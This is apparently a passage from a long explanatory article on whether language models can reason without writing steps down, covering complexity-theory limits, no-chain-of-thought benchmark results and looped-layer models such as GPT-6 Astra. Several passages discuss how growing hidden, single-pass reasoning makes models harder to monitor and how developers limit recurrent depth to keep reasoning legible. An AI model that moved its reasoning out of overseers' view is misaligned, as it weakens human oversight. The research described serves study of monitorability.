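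The objection is weaker where there is no known shortcut. A network that has to apply rules one after another can complete roughly as many rounds as it has layers, or a few times that number if each layer does several rounds' work. A problem that takes a few hundred rounds, and that nobody knows how to compress, could then be too long for a model with a hundred layers. Even a very small computer program can take that many steps.

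If no constant-depth solver can handle every long sequence of five-cup shuffles, none can handle nearly all of them either. A standard argument shows this by turning a solver that is right on most sequences into one that is right on all of them. First, disguise the sequence by inserting a random shuffle and then its reverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles. These cancel out. Then regroup, so that every original shuffle absorbs the random ones next to it. The new sequence looks random but has the same overall effect, apart from one last random shuffle that is easy to undo. A solver that is right on most random sequences can therefore try many disguises of a hard one and take the most common answer. Hard cases may still be rare in other problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow suggests in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even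 if some much harder problems have no efficient general solution, neural networks might "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

The second weakness is that the argument about five cups rests on a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the transformer stays within TC⁰, but nobody has proved that the five-cup game lies outside it. That requires TC⁰ and NC¹ to be different, which still seems to be an open question. None of the November 2026 papers in ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), where researchers post new results in complexity theory, reports a proof that they differ.

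The nearest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and the question is closely related to whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Proofs of this kind are hard because they must rule out every efficient method, including every setting of a neural network's parameters.

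Wide agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that a conjecture is true either. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he responded by lowering his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP.

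If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be the same, constant-depth circuits could handle any number of five-cup shuffles, and the limit would lose its best-known example. The limit on following rules with two conditions would still hold unless TC⁰ contains all of P, which would be far more surprising. The case against fixed depth is therefore safest for problems with no known shortcut of any kind.

### Having a solution and learning it

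A network that could represent a solution may never learn it. Merrill and Sabharwal set the parameters in their constructions by hand, and Mozer and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a solution exists. This matters only for theorems about what a network can compute, because if no setting of the parameters solves a problem, training can't find one.

The experiment with the 60 shuffles gives a partial answer. The trained networks needed 4.8 more layers each time the number of shuffles in a sequence doubled, close to the 4 in the hand-made construction. With 24 layers, the construction guarantees only 16 shuffles, while the trained networks reached about 310. The formula therefore gives a sufficient number of layers, and a network may need far fewer.

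But the training conditions were unusually favourable. The models trained on 100 million examples of a single task and were given the correct result after every shuffle, not only at the end. A model trained on ordinary text gets hardly any feedback like that, and it has to use the same layers for everything else it does. The experiment shows that training can find the shortcut, but not how often it does so in deployed models.

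With chain of thought, a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can solve any problem in P, but only if its parameters make it write the right ones. The theorem likewise doesn't show how to find those parameters, or whether training a model to predict text and rewarding it for correct answers will find them.

### What each view can use

Supporters of scaling can fairly argue that a task that people do in sequence may not be sequential for a network. In the cup game, going from three swaps to three hundred multiplies the steps by a hundred but raises the number of rounds only from two to nine. This also makes the idea of a fixed multiple easier to defend than it first seemed, at least for tasks with a compact shortcut. But not all growth in size is equal, because a network with ten times as many parameters and the same number of layers can handle only slightly more swaps.

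People who think reasoning needs its own mechanisms can point to P-complete problems. If the usual conjectures hold, a fixed stack of layers can't follow arbitrarily long chains of rules with two conditions each, however it is trained. This is a good argument for some kind of repetition, but not for symbols or any particular memory design. It also leaves open whether the repetition should happen inside the network or in the text.

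The theorem about P is the best mathematical support for the view that written steps supply the missing mechanisms, because it means an ordinary transformer needs nothing else to run any efficient procedure. The text has to be long, though, since in theory a model gains almost nothing from writing only a few words. Efficient procedures also may not cover everything people want from search. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. If P and NP are different, neither loops nor a reasonable amount of text will make the general form of that problem easy, and a solver has to depend on good guesses about where to look.

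## How much reasoning models do without writing anything down

The theorems about fixed depth limit what a forward pass could compute even with the best possible parameters. They don't show how much reasoning a trained model does in one pass. Researchers test this by making models answer immediately, without writing out any steps, and checking which questions they still get right.

### Fourteen models answer at once

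*Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, June 2026) reports the broadest measurement so far of what models can do without writing down their reasoning. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, software tool use and AI safety. They wrote a prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format so that the models could not write any reasoning before the answer.

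The headline results leave out tasks with long answers, which would give the model its loop of text back.

The researchers also measured how hard each question was, mainly by the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with such times, and for others the researchers ran small trials with people. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and then had it estimate the times.

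A second way to measure a question's length uses a model instead of people. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, tried each question eight times with written steps. The researchers counted the reasoning tokens in the shortest successful attempt and used that number as the question's length. They dropped questions the model never solved.

### Working out a 50% horizon

Ward and colleagues estimated the time horizon by fitting a logistic curve that relates success to task length, $p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)$. Here $p$ is the chance that the model solves a question, $t$ is the time people need for it, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, whatever $k$ is.

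Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute questions and 20% of sixteen-minute questions. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short questions and 1 to 4 on the long ones. On this curve the odds equal $(h/t)^k$, so $h^k = 4$ and $(h/16)^k = 1/4$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $16^k = 16$, so $k = 1$ and $h = 4$. The model has a horizon of four minutes, and the curve predicts it will solve a third of eight-minute questions.

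A real fit uses thousands of questions, corrects for lucky guesses and gives every benchmark the same weight. GPT-5.5's horizon is then about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes, according to the team's follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The growth rate is somewhat more certain, with the horizon doubling every 373 days (167 to 691). Measured in o3-mini's tokens, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571).

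The estimated human times seem to have little effect on the result. Using only the questions that real people had timed, the doubling time was 349 days, although the interval widened to 166 to 1,883 days. The token measure, which doesn't use human times, gives a similar rate.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benchmarks include factual recall, and a model that has memorised an answer gets credit for the minutes a person would spend working it out. The results may also underestimate what a model can do, because answering instantly is unusual for a model trained to reason at length.

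### Where the curves part

Horizons with and without written steps grew at about the same rate up to GPT-4, but after that, horizons with written steps grew faster. The evaluation group METR measured a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. At that rate, a horizon grows about 65-fold in three years, compared with about 8-fold if it doubles every 373 days. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they think produced most of the gains since GPT-4.

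METR's tasks are all software and *Think Fast* covers many subjects, so the two curves aren't directly comparable. But the tasks differed in the same way before GPT-4, when the curves rose at similar rates, so this difference can't easily explain why they later diverged.

Growth has been slow within a single forward pass and much faster with text, as one would expect if written steps supply the missing mechanisms. People who think reasoning needs mechanisms of its own can cite this gap, since text gives models a loop and a record to work from. Supporters of scaling can reasonably reply that growth without text has continued, with an eightfold gain in three years. Laboratories have also put a great deal of effort into training models to reason in text, so the slower growth without it may partly reflect what they chose to work on.

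None of this shows how many dependent steps a model takes in one pass. A network can do in parallel some of the work that takes a person minutes, so a rising time horizon could come from width alone. Tests that fix the number of dependent steps are more useful here.

### Six rounds of deduction

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to answer immediately whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. Given the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if A and B, then C", a solver can derive B in one round and C in the next, so C has a logical depth of 2. The training problems had at most 30 statements and a logical depth of at most 6.

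Networks easily learn shortcuts on problems like these. In the original data, a conclusion that appeared more often in the problem was more likely to be provable (a correlation of 0.43), so a network could do fairly well by counting those appearances. Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.08.

They also trained each network both to answer directly and to write out derivations, while preventing the direct answers from drawing on the derivations. This joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points, averaged over several versions of an eight-layer network.

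The table gives the accuracy of direct answers on problems of logical depth 6, where guessing gets 50%. Width here is the length of the list of numbers at each position.

| Layers | Width | Rules with one condition | Rules with three conditions | Unfamiliar kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 85% | 58% | 54% |
| 2 | 512 | 73% | 53% | 52% |
| 4 | 128 | 88% | 60% | 56% |
| 4 | 512 | 92% | 67% | 57% |
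| 8 | 128 | 95% | 78% | 59% |
| 8 | 512 | 96% | 83% | 63% |

Going from two layers to eight helped more than making the networks four times as wide, even though the extra width adds far more parameters. Width made a statistically significant difference only in the four-layer networks.

On the unfamiliar problems, which came from a different generator, even networks with eight layers did little better than guessing, so Vompa and Tammet kept adding layers. At 128 layers, direct answers were about as accurate as answers with written steps on problems within the six rounds used in training. On problems of 7 to 12 rounds, the networks still did better when they wrote out the steps.

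So a plain stack of layers can learn real deduction in a single pass, on a type of problem for which nobody knows a general shortcut. Applying the rules round by round should take about six layers for six rounds, but these networks needed many times that. Vompa and Tammet call the growth in layers essentially exponential and can't fully explain it. If large language models need anything like this many extra layers, supporters of scaling can still say that one-pass deduction improves with size, but it would be hard to argue that it needs only a modest multiple of a perception network's size.

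Vompa and Tammet also looked for the layer at which the right answer could first be read from an eight-layer network's internal activity. With one-condition rules, a problem of depth $\delta$ needed about $\log_2 \delta$ layers, as if the network were merging neighbouring rules into longer ones. With three-condition rules, it needed about one layer per round. This matches the division in complexity theory between rules with one condition and rules with several.

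In another version, a single layer ran eight times. It scored about 7 points higher on the unfamiliar problems than eight separate layers did, but only when the layers included the usual second calculation after attention.

All of these are toy problems, and the networks received labels that ordinary text doesn't have, marking which words were facts, conditions and conclusions.

### Chains of remembered facts

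Language models have more trouble when they have to recall each link of a chain from memory. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. A model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each lookup is called a hop. Greenblatt combined largely unrelated facts to make memorisation unlikely, and chose them so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

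GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. With three hops the scores fell to 3.9%, 7% and 34%. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. (Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and had to count any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, so there is a small chance that some hidden steps got through.)

In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time when it had to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. A network can recall both numbers at the same time because neither depends on the other. The score dropped to 7% when the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which takes one more recall after the addition.

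The difficulty seems to come partly from having to recall a new fact halfway through a forward pass. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 handled two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Earlier studies cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also support this explanation, finding that models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but later layers fail to use it. If a network stores much of its knowledge in its early layers, a linking fact retrieved in the middle layers may come too late for the next lookup.

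*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control against memorisation. The researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so no text on the internet could have combined them. The models failed to combine two invented facts even though they knew both, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

Smaller models often fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had them complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500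 tokens of unrelated text.

Adding meaningless text to a prompt can improve a model's answers. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. A fixed count can't record an intermediate result in words, so the extra tokens allow more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence. Some failures that seem to come from too few sequential steps must therefore come from too little parallel computation, which is a point in favour of scaling.

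### GPT-6 Astra's jump

In September 2026 the limit moved. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. Several ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a certain city's airport is named. They differ in how they identify the city:

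| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. That is a large improvement for one generation, and memorised answers can't easily explain it because the questions were new. Astra's limit is still low by human standards. Subramani thinks people who know the facts could answer, in under two minutes, even the questions Astra often misses.

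Astra looks far stronger when problems are measured by how long they take people. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that take them at most about 6 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

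*Think Fast* reran 37 of its benchmarks on Astra and found it hard to calculate a horizon. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and locating the point of 50% success requires enough questions that the model fails. On short-answer questions, the raw fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but success fell so slowly with task length ($k$ was only 0.28) that the same curve put 80% success at one minute.

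The team then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes. In June they had projected about 7 minutes for 2028, so growth has clearly sped up, but the exact figure depends heavily on the assumed results for the hypothetical tasks.

The separate scores in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* are easier to interpret:

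| Benchmark, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups, up to ten long | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, short answers | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, short answers | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Chollet's case drew on the fact that ARC scores hardly moved until models began to work at length on each puzzle. Astra now gets most of the first set right without writing out any steps, which counts against his case. The short-answer versions it was given aren't the official test, and it may have seen some of the puzzles in training. Even so, it is hard to argue that puzzles of this kind require a search carried out in text.

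Astra made much less progress on sudoku, crosswords and KenKen. A person solving these puzzles often has to try something, notice a conflict and undo it, and a single pass may handle this kind of work worst.

Filler also helps Astra. Counting to 500 after the question raised its chance-corrected score in competition mathematics by about 12 points, so even this model still benefits from extra width.

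### Better prediction or a different design?

One possible cause of the jump is that the base model became better at predicting text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the loss that pretraining reduces. OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity become finished models that can do more reasoning without writing it down.

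OpenAI's models have recently improved on this measure unusually fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A jump in no-CoT ability in the same year is roughly what one would expect from the correlation.

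This seems to support Gwern's argument that the last small reductions in prediction error require reasoning. It is weaker evidence that size is what matters, because loss can also fall with better data, longer training or a better design, and a correlation across finished models can't separate these causes.

Astra's design may explain its scores, because the model reportedly runs some of its layers in a loop. If the loop runs a fixed number of times, the forward pass still counts as perception-like computation, and supporters of scaling can cite the scores as evidence. If it runs more times on harder questions, the scores support recursion instead.

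Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to compare models without settling that. It builds on a measure of the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through something a person can interpret, such as written text. Under this measure, a loop counts for as many steps as it adds. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

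If that is right, extra depth seems too small a change to explain the improvement by itself. GPT-4 failed nine out of ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, while Astra often answers four- or five-hop questions with at most twice GPT-4's depth. Training may have taught newer models to use their layers much better. Subramani suspects that the loop helps because it sends intermediate results back through early layers that hold remembered facts, giving the model another chance to look something up. If so, doubling the depth with separate layers would help less. Testing this would require networks that are trained on the same data and differ only in whether their layers repeat, because Astra and older models also differ in their training.

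## Recursion: running the same layers repeatedly

A looped model gains depth by reusing its layers. Its first layers turn the input into lists of numbers, as in any transformer. A middle block of layers then runs several times. Each run after the first takes the previous run's output, usually along with the original input. The last layers turn the result into an answer. To decide when the loop stops, designers can fix the number of runs in advance, train the network to signal when to stop, or let the loop run for a while and keep the answer with the highest confidence.

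If the block has 12 layers and runs 4 times, the input goes through 48 layers in sequence. This takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary 48-layer network, because repeating a layer takes as much computation as running it the first time. But the looped network stores the parameters of only 12 layers, a quarter as many.

Running each layer twice saves less than half of a whole model's parameters. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, whose article 华尔街见闻 translated, about a quarter of its 3 billion parameters convert tokens into numbers and back, and looping doesn't reduce those. With 44 separate layers, the model would have about 5.25 billion parameters, so looping saves about 43%.

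Running the block twice doesn't save working memory either, because each pass produces its own set of intermediate results. A transformer stores these for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. Nanbeige's developers tried making both passes share one set, but the model got worse. They also found that a third pass helped, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

### Harder problems, more runs

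The Universal Transformer of 2018 already reused its layers in this way and could vary the number of repetitions. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained looped networks on easy problems, then gave them harder ones and let the loop run for longer, which isn't possible with an ordinary network.

One task was to read a string of ones and zeros and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. This is the two-cup game with an answer after each turn. The other tasks were finding the shortest path through a maze and the best move in a chess puzzle. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks of the same depth with separate parameters for each block.

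At equal depth, looped networks did modestly better than ordinary ones. After training on 32-digit strings, looped networks with a depth of 48 layers got 35% of 40-digit strings right, compared with 23% for ordinary networks. When the researchers ran the loop more times, accuracy on the longer strings rose above 90%. Extra runs also helped with mazes. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 runs of the block solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% with five more runs. These gains required no change to the networks' parameters. An ordinary network can't add depth this way because its number of layers is fixed, and even the best ordinary networks in the study, with up to 68 layers, were far less accurate on the strings.

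The researchers also read the looped network's answer after each run. On the strings, the network settled the digits roughly in order, starting with the first. So it had learned something close to the obvious step-by-step method, which would explain why longer strings needed more runs.

### Loops against equally deep networks

These were small networks with one task each. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to language models. It tested each looped model against two others, one with the same parameters but no repetition, and one with the same depth but separate parameters in every layer.

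The researchers started with simple problems and allowed no written steps. A 12-layer transformer added 32 three-digit numbers correctly every time. A single layer never got the sum right, but a single layer trained to run 12 times was right 99.6% of the time. In another task, the model had to follow a chain of 32 jumps back through a string of letters. Six separate layers scored 99.6%, one layer 49%, and one layer run six times 99.5%. Six layers making one jump each could not cover 32 jumps, so the six-layer network and the repeated layer had both presumably learned to combine jumps, much like the pairwise method for shuffles.

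Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. The table's last column covers small puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which need no outside knowledge. All scores are percentages except perplexity, where lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Variable puzzles |
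|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

On questions answered from memory, looping the 12-layer model closed only about a third of the gap to the 24-layer model. On maths problems and variable puzzles, the looped model outperformed the 24-layer model despite having half as many layer parameters. Storing facts seems to depend on the number of parameters, while reasoning seems to benefit more from depth.

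The perplexity results fit poorly with Gwern's argument that reasoning comes from reducing prediction error. The model that ran 12 layers twice predicted text worse than the 24-layer model but did better at maths. Lower error may still bring better reasoning among models of the same design, but the design matters too.

A further experiment suggests that the benefit may come from learning one step worth repeating, rather than from the loop itself. A loop is just the surest way to force a network to learn such a step. Saunshi and colleagues trained another ordinary 24-layer model, with no loop, and added a term to the training objective that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The groups ended up nearly identical, although each kept its own parameters. Perplexity hardly changed (7.38), but the score on maths problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and on variable puzzles from 47.5%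 to 57.2%. The strength of the added term mattered a good deal, since a weaker version lowered the score on variable puzzles to 42.5%.

The same idea would explain why, in Vompa and Tammet's deduction experiments, one layer run eight times did better on unfamiliar problems than eight separate layers.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can in principle reproduce $T$ steps of written reasoning with $T$ loops. Each loop can hold more information than a written step, because it updates the numbers at every position while a written step adds only one token. But the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and the models in the table did not come close to replacing written reasoning with loops.

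### Larger looped language models

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. Users can choose how many times the model runs its repeated block of layers. More runs improved its scores on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, up to the amount of computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would use. This comparison covers only computation and doesn't mean that the model performed as well as one with 50 billion parameters.

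*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes two of ByteDance's Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both run their layers four times and also learn during training how much depth to use. They matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks.

That comparison involves models from other developers, which differ in more than their loops, so the controlled experiments in the Ouro paper are more informative. In those experiments, looping didn't let a model store more knowledge but made it better at manipulating the knowledge it had. On two-hop questions, like the one about Tesla's age at death, looping should therefore help a model combine the two facts but not remember them. This agrees with the results of Saunshi and colleagues, and with Subramani's guess about why GPT-6 Astra became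 so much better at such questions.

### Seven million parameters

The smallest looped models have had the most surprising scores. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025 has 27 million parameters in a hierarchy of loops. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which followed within months, has a single network with 7 million parameters.

TRM stores the question, its current answer and a set of internal working numbers. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, the network first updates the working numbers several times, using all three. It then uses the working numbers to revise the answer, and repeats this procedure up to 16 times. Given a sudoku, it can fill in the entire grid badly at first and correct it later.

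*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, October 2026) presents InfiLoop, a 7-million-parameter model that builds on TRM. The paper lists these scores, in per cent, with each system given two guesses on the ARC puzzles.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
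| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9 | 87.4 | 49.1 | 13.6 |

DeepSeek R1 dates from early 2025, and newer language models have since outscored all of these systems on ARC. The Sudoku results are more interesting because Sudoku is one of the puzzles where Astra's immediate answers had improved least. A tiny network that runs its layers many times can evidently learn a procedure that a very large network doesn't carry out in one pass.

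The hierarchy in HRM contributed little. TRM, which has no such hierarchy, scored higher with about a quarter of the parameters. ARC Prize's *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) had already found that HRM did nearly as well when an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced its hierarchical architecture. The outer loop, which repeatedly refines the answer, contributed much more to performance.

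Critics usually object that each of these models can solve only one kind of puzzle. InfiLoop's sudoku network was trained on 1,000 sudokus, each in 1,000 disguised versions, and the mazes and ARC puzzles required separate training. A conventional program of a few dozen lines can solve any sudoku without error. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that HRM was also trained from scratch on the competition's own tasks, and that TRM stores a learned code for each task. Skill at one puzzle family doesn't count as general reasoning under the definition used here. But the results do show that a network with very few parameters can learn a long procedure from examples, as long as it can run the procedure in a loop.

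*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model with few parameters can still take a lot of computation to run. InfiLoop's sudoku score kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. If each step is one run of a layer, 20,000 steps make 10,000 passes through its two-layer block, which takes about as much arithmetic per grid cell as one pass through an ordinary network with 70 billion parameters.

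The ARC scores also depend on techniques outside the loop. In the usual method, the model solves many rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of a puzzle, a program converts the answers back, and the most common ones become the official guesses. *LoopViT* (2026) describes a looped vision model with 11.2 million parameters that beats a 73-million-parameter ensemble on ARC-AGI-1, but the model also trains further on altered copies of each puzzle before answering. These techniques are legitimate, but they add computation that the parameter counts don't measure.

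### Latent overthinking

More loops can also reduce a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained TRM and InfiLoop on the same loop schedule and ran both for 72 rounds of sudoku solving, with 26 layer runs in each round. TRM reached its best accuracy, 62.2%, after 468 layer runs. After 1,872 runs, its accuracy had fallen to 58.1%, while InfiLoop's had risen to 90.9%.

Li and colleagues call the decline "latent overthinking". The loop keeps changing the network's internal numbers after finding a correct result, and some changes destroy that result. In the second half of the run, TRM changed 20.9% of its correctly filled cells to wrong values at least once, compared with 2.4% for InfiLoop. Among the puzzles both models solved in the first half, TRM had lost 19.7% of its solutions 36 rounds later, while InfiLoop had lost none.

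TRM's rule for the next round explains why this can happen. The new output simply replaces the old state, so anything that the new output leaves out is gone. InfiLoop moves only part of the way:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\,s_{\text{old}} + g\,u, \qquad g = \frac{w}{w + F}$$

$s$ is the state, $u$ is the block's new output, and $g$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance from $s$ to $u$ that the state moves. The network gives each new output a weight $w$ that depends on its content. $F$ is the total weight of the earlier outputs, which shrinks by a learned factor at every step so that old outputs count for less. If $F$ is 9, a new output with a weight of 1 moves the state a tenth of the way, and one with a weight of 81 moves it nine tenths. TRM in effect always sets $g$ to 1.

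After training, the step size was small while a sudoku was unsolved, large in the round that solved it, and close to zero afterwards. The model had in effect learned a stopping rule without being trained to stop.

Part of the gap between the two models may come from the schedule. TRM scored 73.6% when Li and colleagues retrained it with its original recipe, compared with 62.2% here. But the loss of finished solutions is a separate problem, and anyone who hopes to improve reasoning just by running a loop for longer has to address it.

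### Rules the model has never seen

Sudoku always has the same rules. *Beyond Memorization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether extra depth helps when a model has to discover the rule for itself. It uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at once according to a local rule. Take the rule that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A row then develops like this:

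- Start: 0001000
- Step 1: 0010100
- Step 2: 0100010
- Step 3: 1010101

In the study, a model sees a short series of rows and must infer the hidden rule, then apply it several times. None of the test rules appeared in training, so the model can't recall an answer. The researchers can easily adjust the difficulty by changing how many further rows they ask for. Some rules of this kind have shortcuts, but one very simple rule can run any computer program, so theorists don't expect a shortcut that works for every rule.

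Most of the network designs learned to find the rule and predicted the next row with high accuracy, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of steps grew. More layers were crucial for handling more steps. Recurrence, memory and extra computation at test time also helped, but each only up to a limit. In a version of the task written as a language game, current language models largely failed at the complex setting.

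This is a fairer test of the loop than sudoku because the rule is new each time, and the results are weaker. Finding the rule, which looks a lot like recognising a pattern, was easy for these networks, but applying it repeatedly was hard. People who think reasoning needs its own mechanisms would expect that difficulty. However, adding loops only moved the limit and did not remove it, which suggests that loops were not all that was missing.

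### Loops in deployed models

GPT-6 Astra is the best-known model that reportedly loops, and OpenAI has said little about how. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that the company uses recurrent depth for part of the model. OpenAI researchers responded to the first news reports by saying they had limited the use of recurrent depth so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Kahn also describes the method as a way to use less computing power on each prompt. Since running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one, the method can only save computation compared with a larger model of similar ability.

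Pachocki said that the depth of current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) report in *Computational depth is all you need* that leading models have had about 100 layers since GPT-3. If GPT-4 did too, a rough estimate is that Astra makes at most about 200 layer runs per token. A 100-layer model could reach 200 by running its middle 50 layers three times. InfiLoop's longest runs on sudoku are about a hundred times that deep.

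However, the layer count is only an upper bound on useful depth. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in a typical transformer contribute very little. Astra could therefore do much more sequential computation than GPT-4 did without being much deeper.

Two other developers announced looped models in November 2026. Thinking Machines Lab said that its Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its new flagship, which has 750 billion parameters.

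Z.ai has published far more detail than OpenAI. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes a model whose first 26 layers run once, next 28 run twice, and last 24 run once. Its 78 separate layers therefore give 106 layer runs, an increase in depth of about a third. Z.ai converted its finished GLM-5 base model to this design through further training, because looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of compute.

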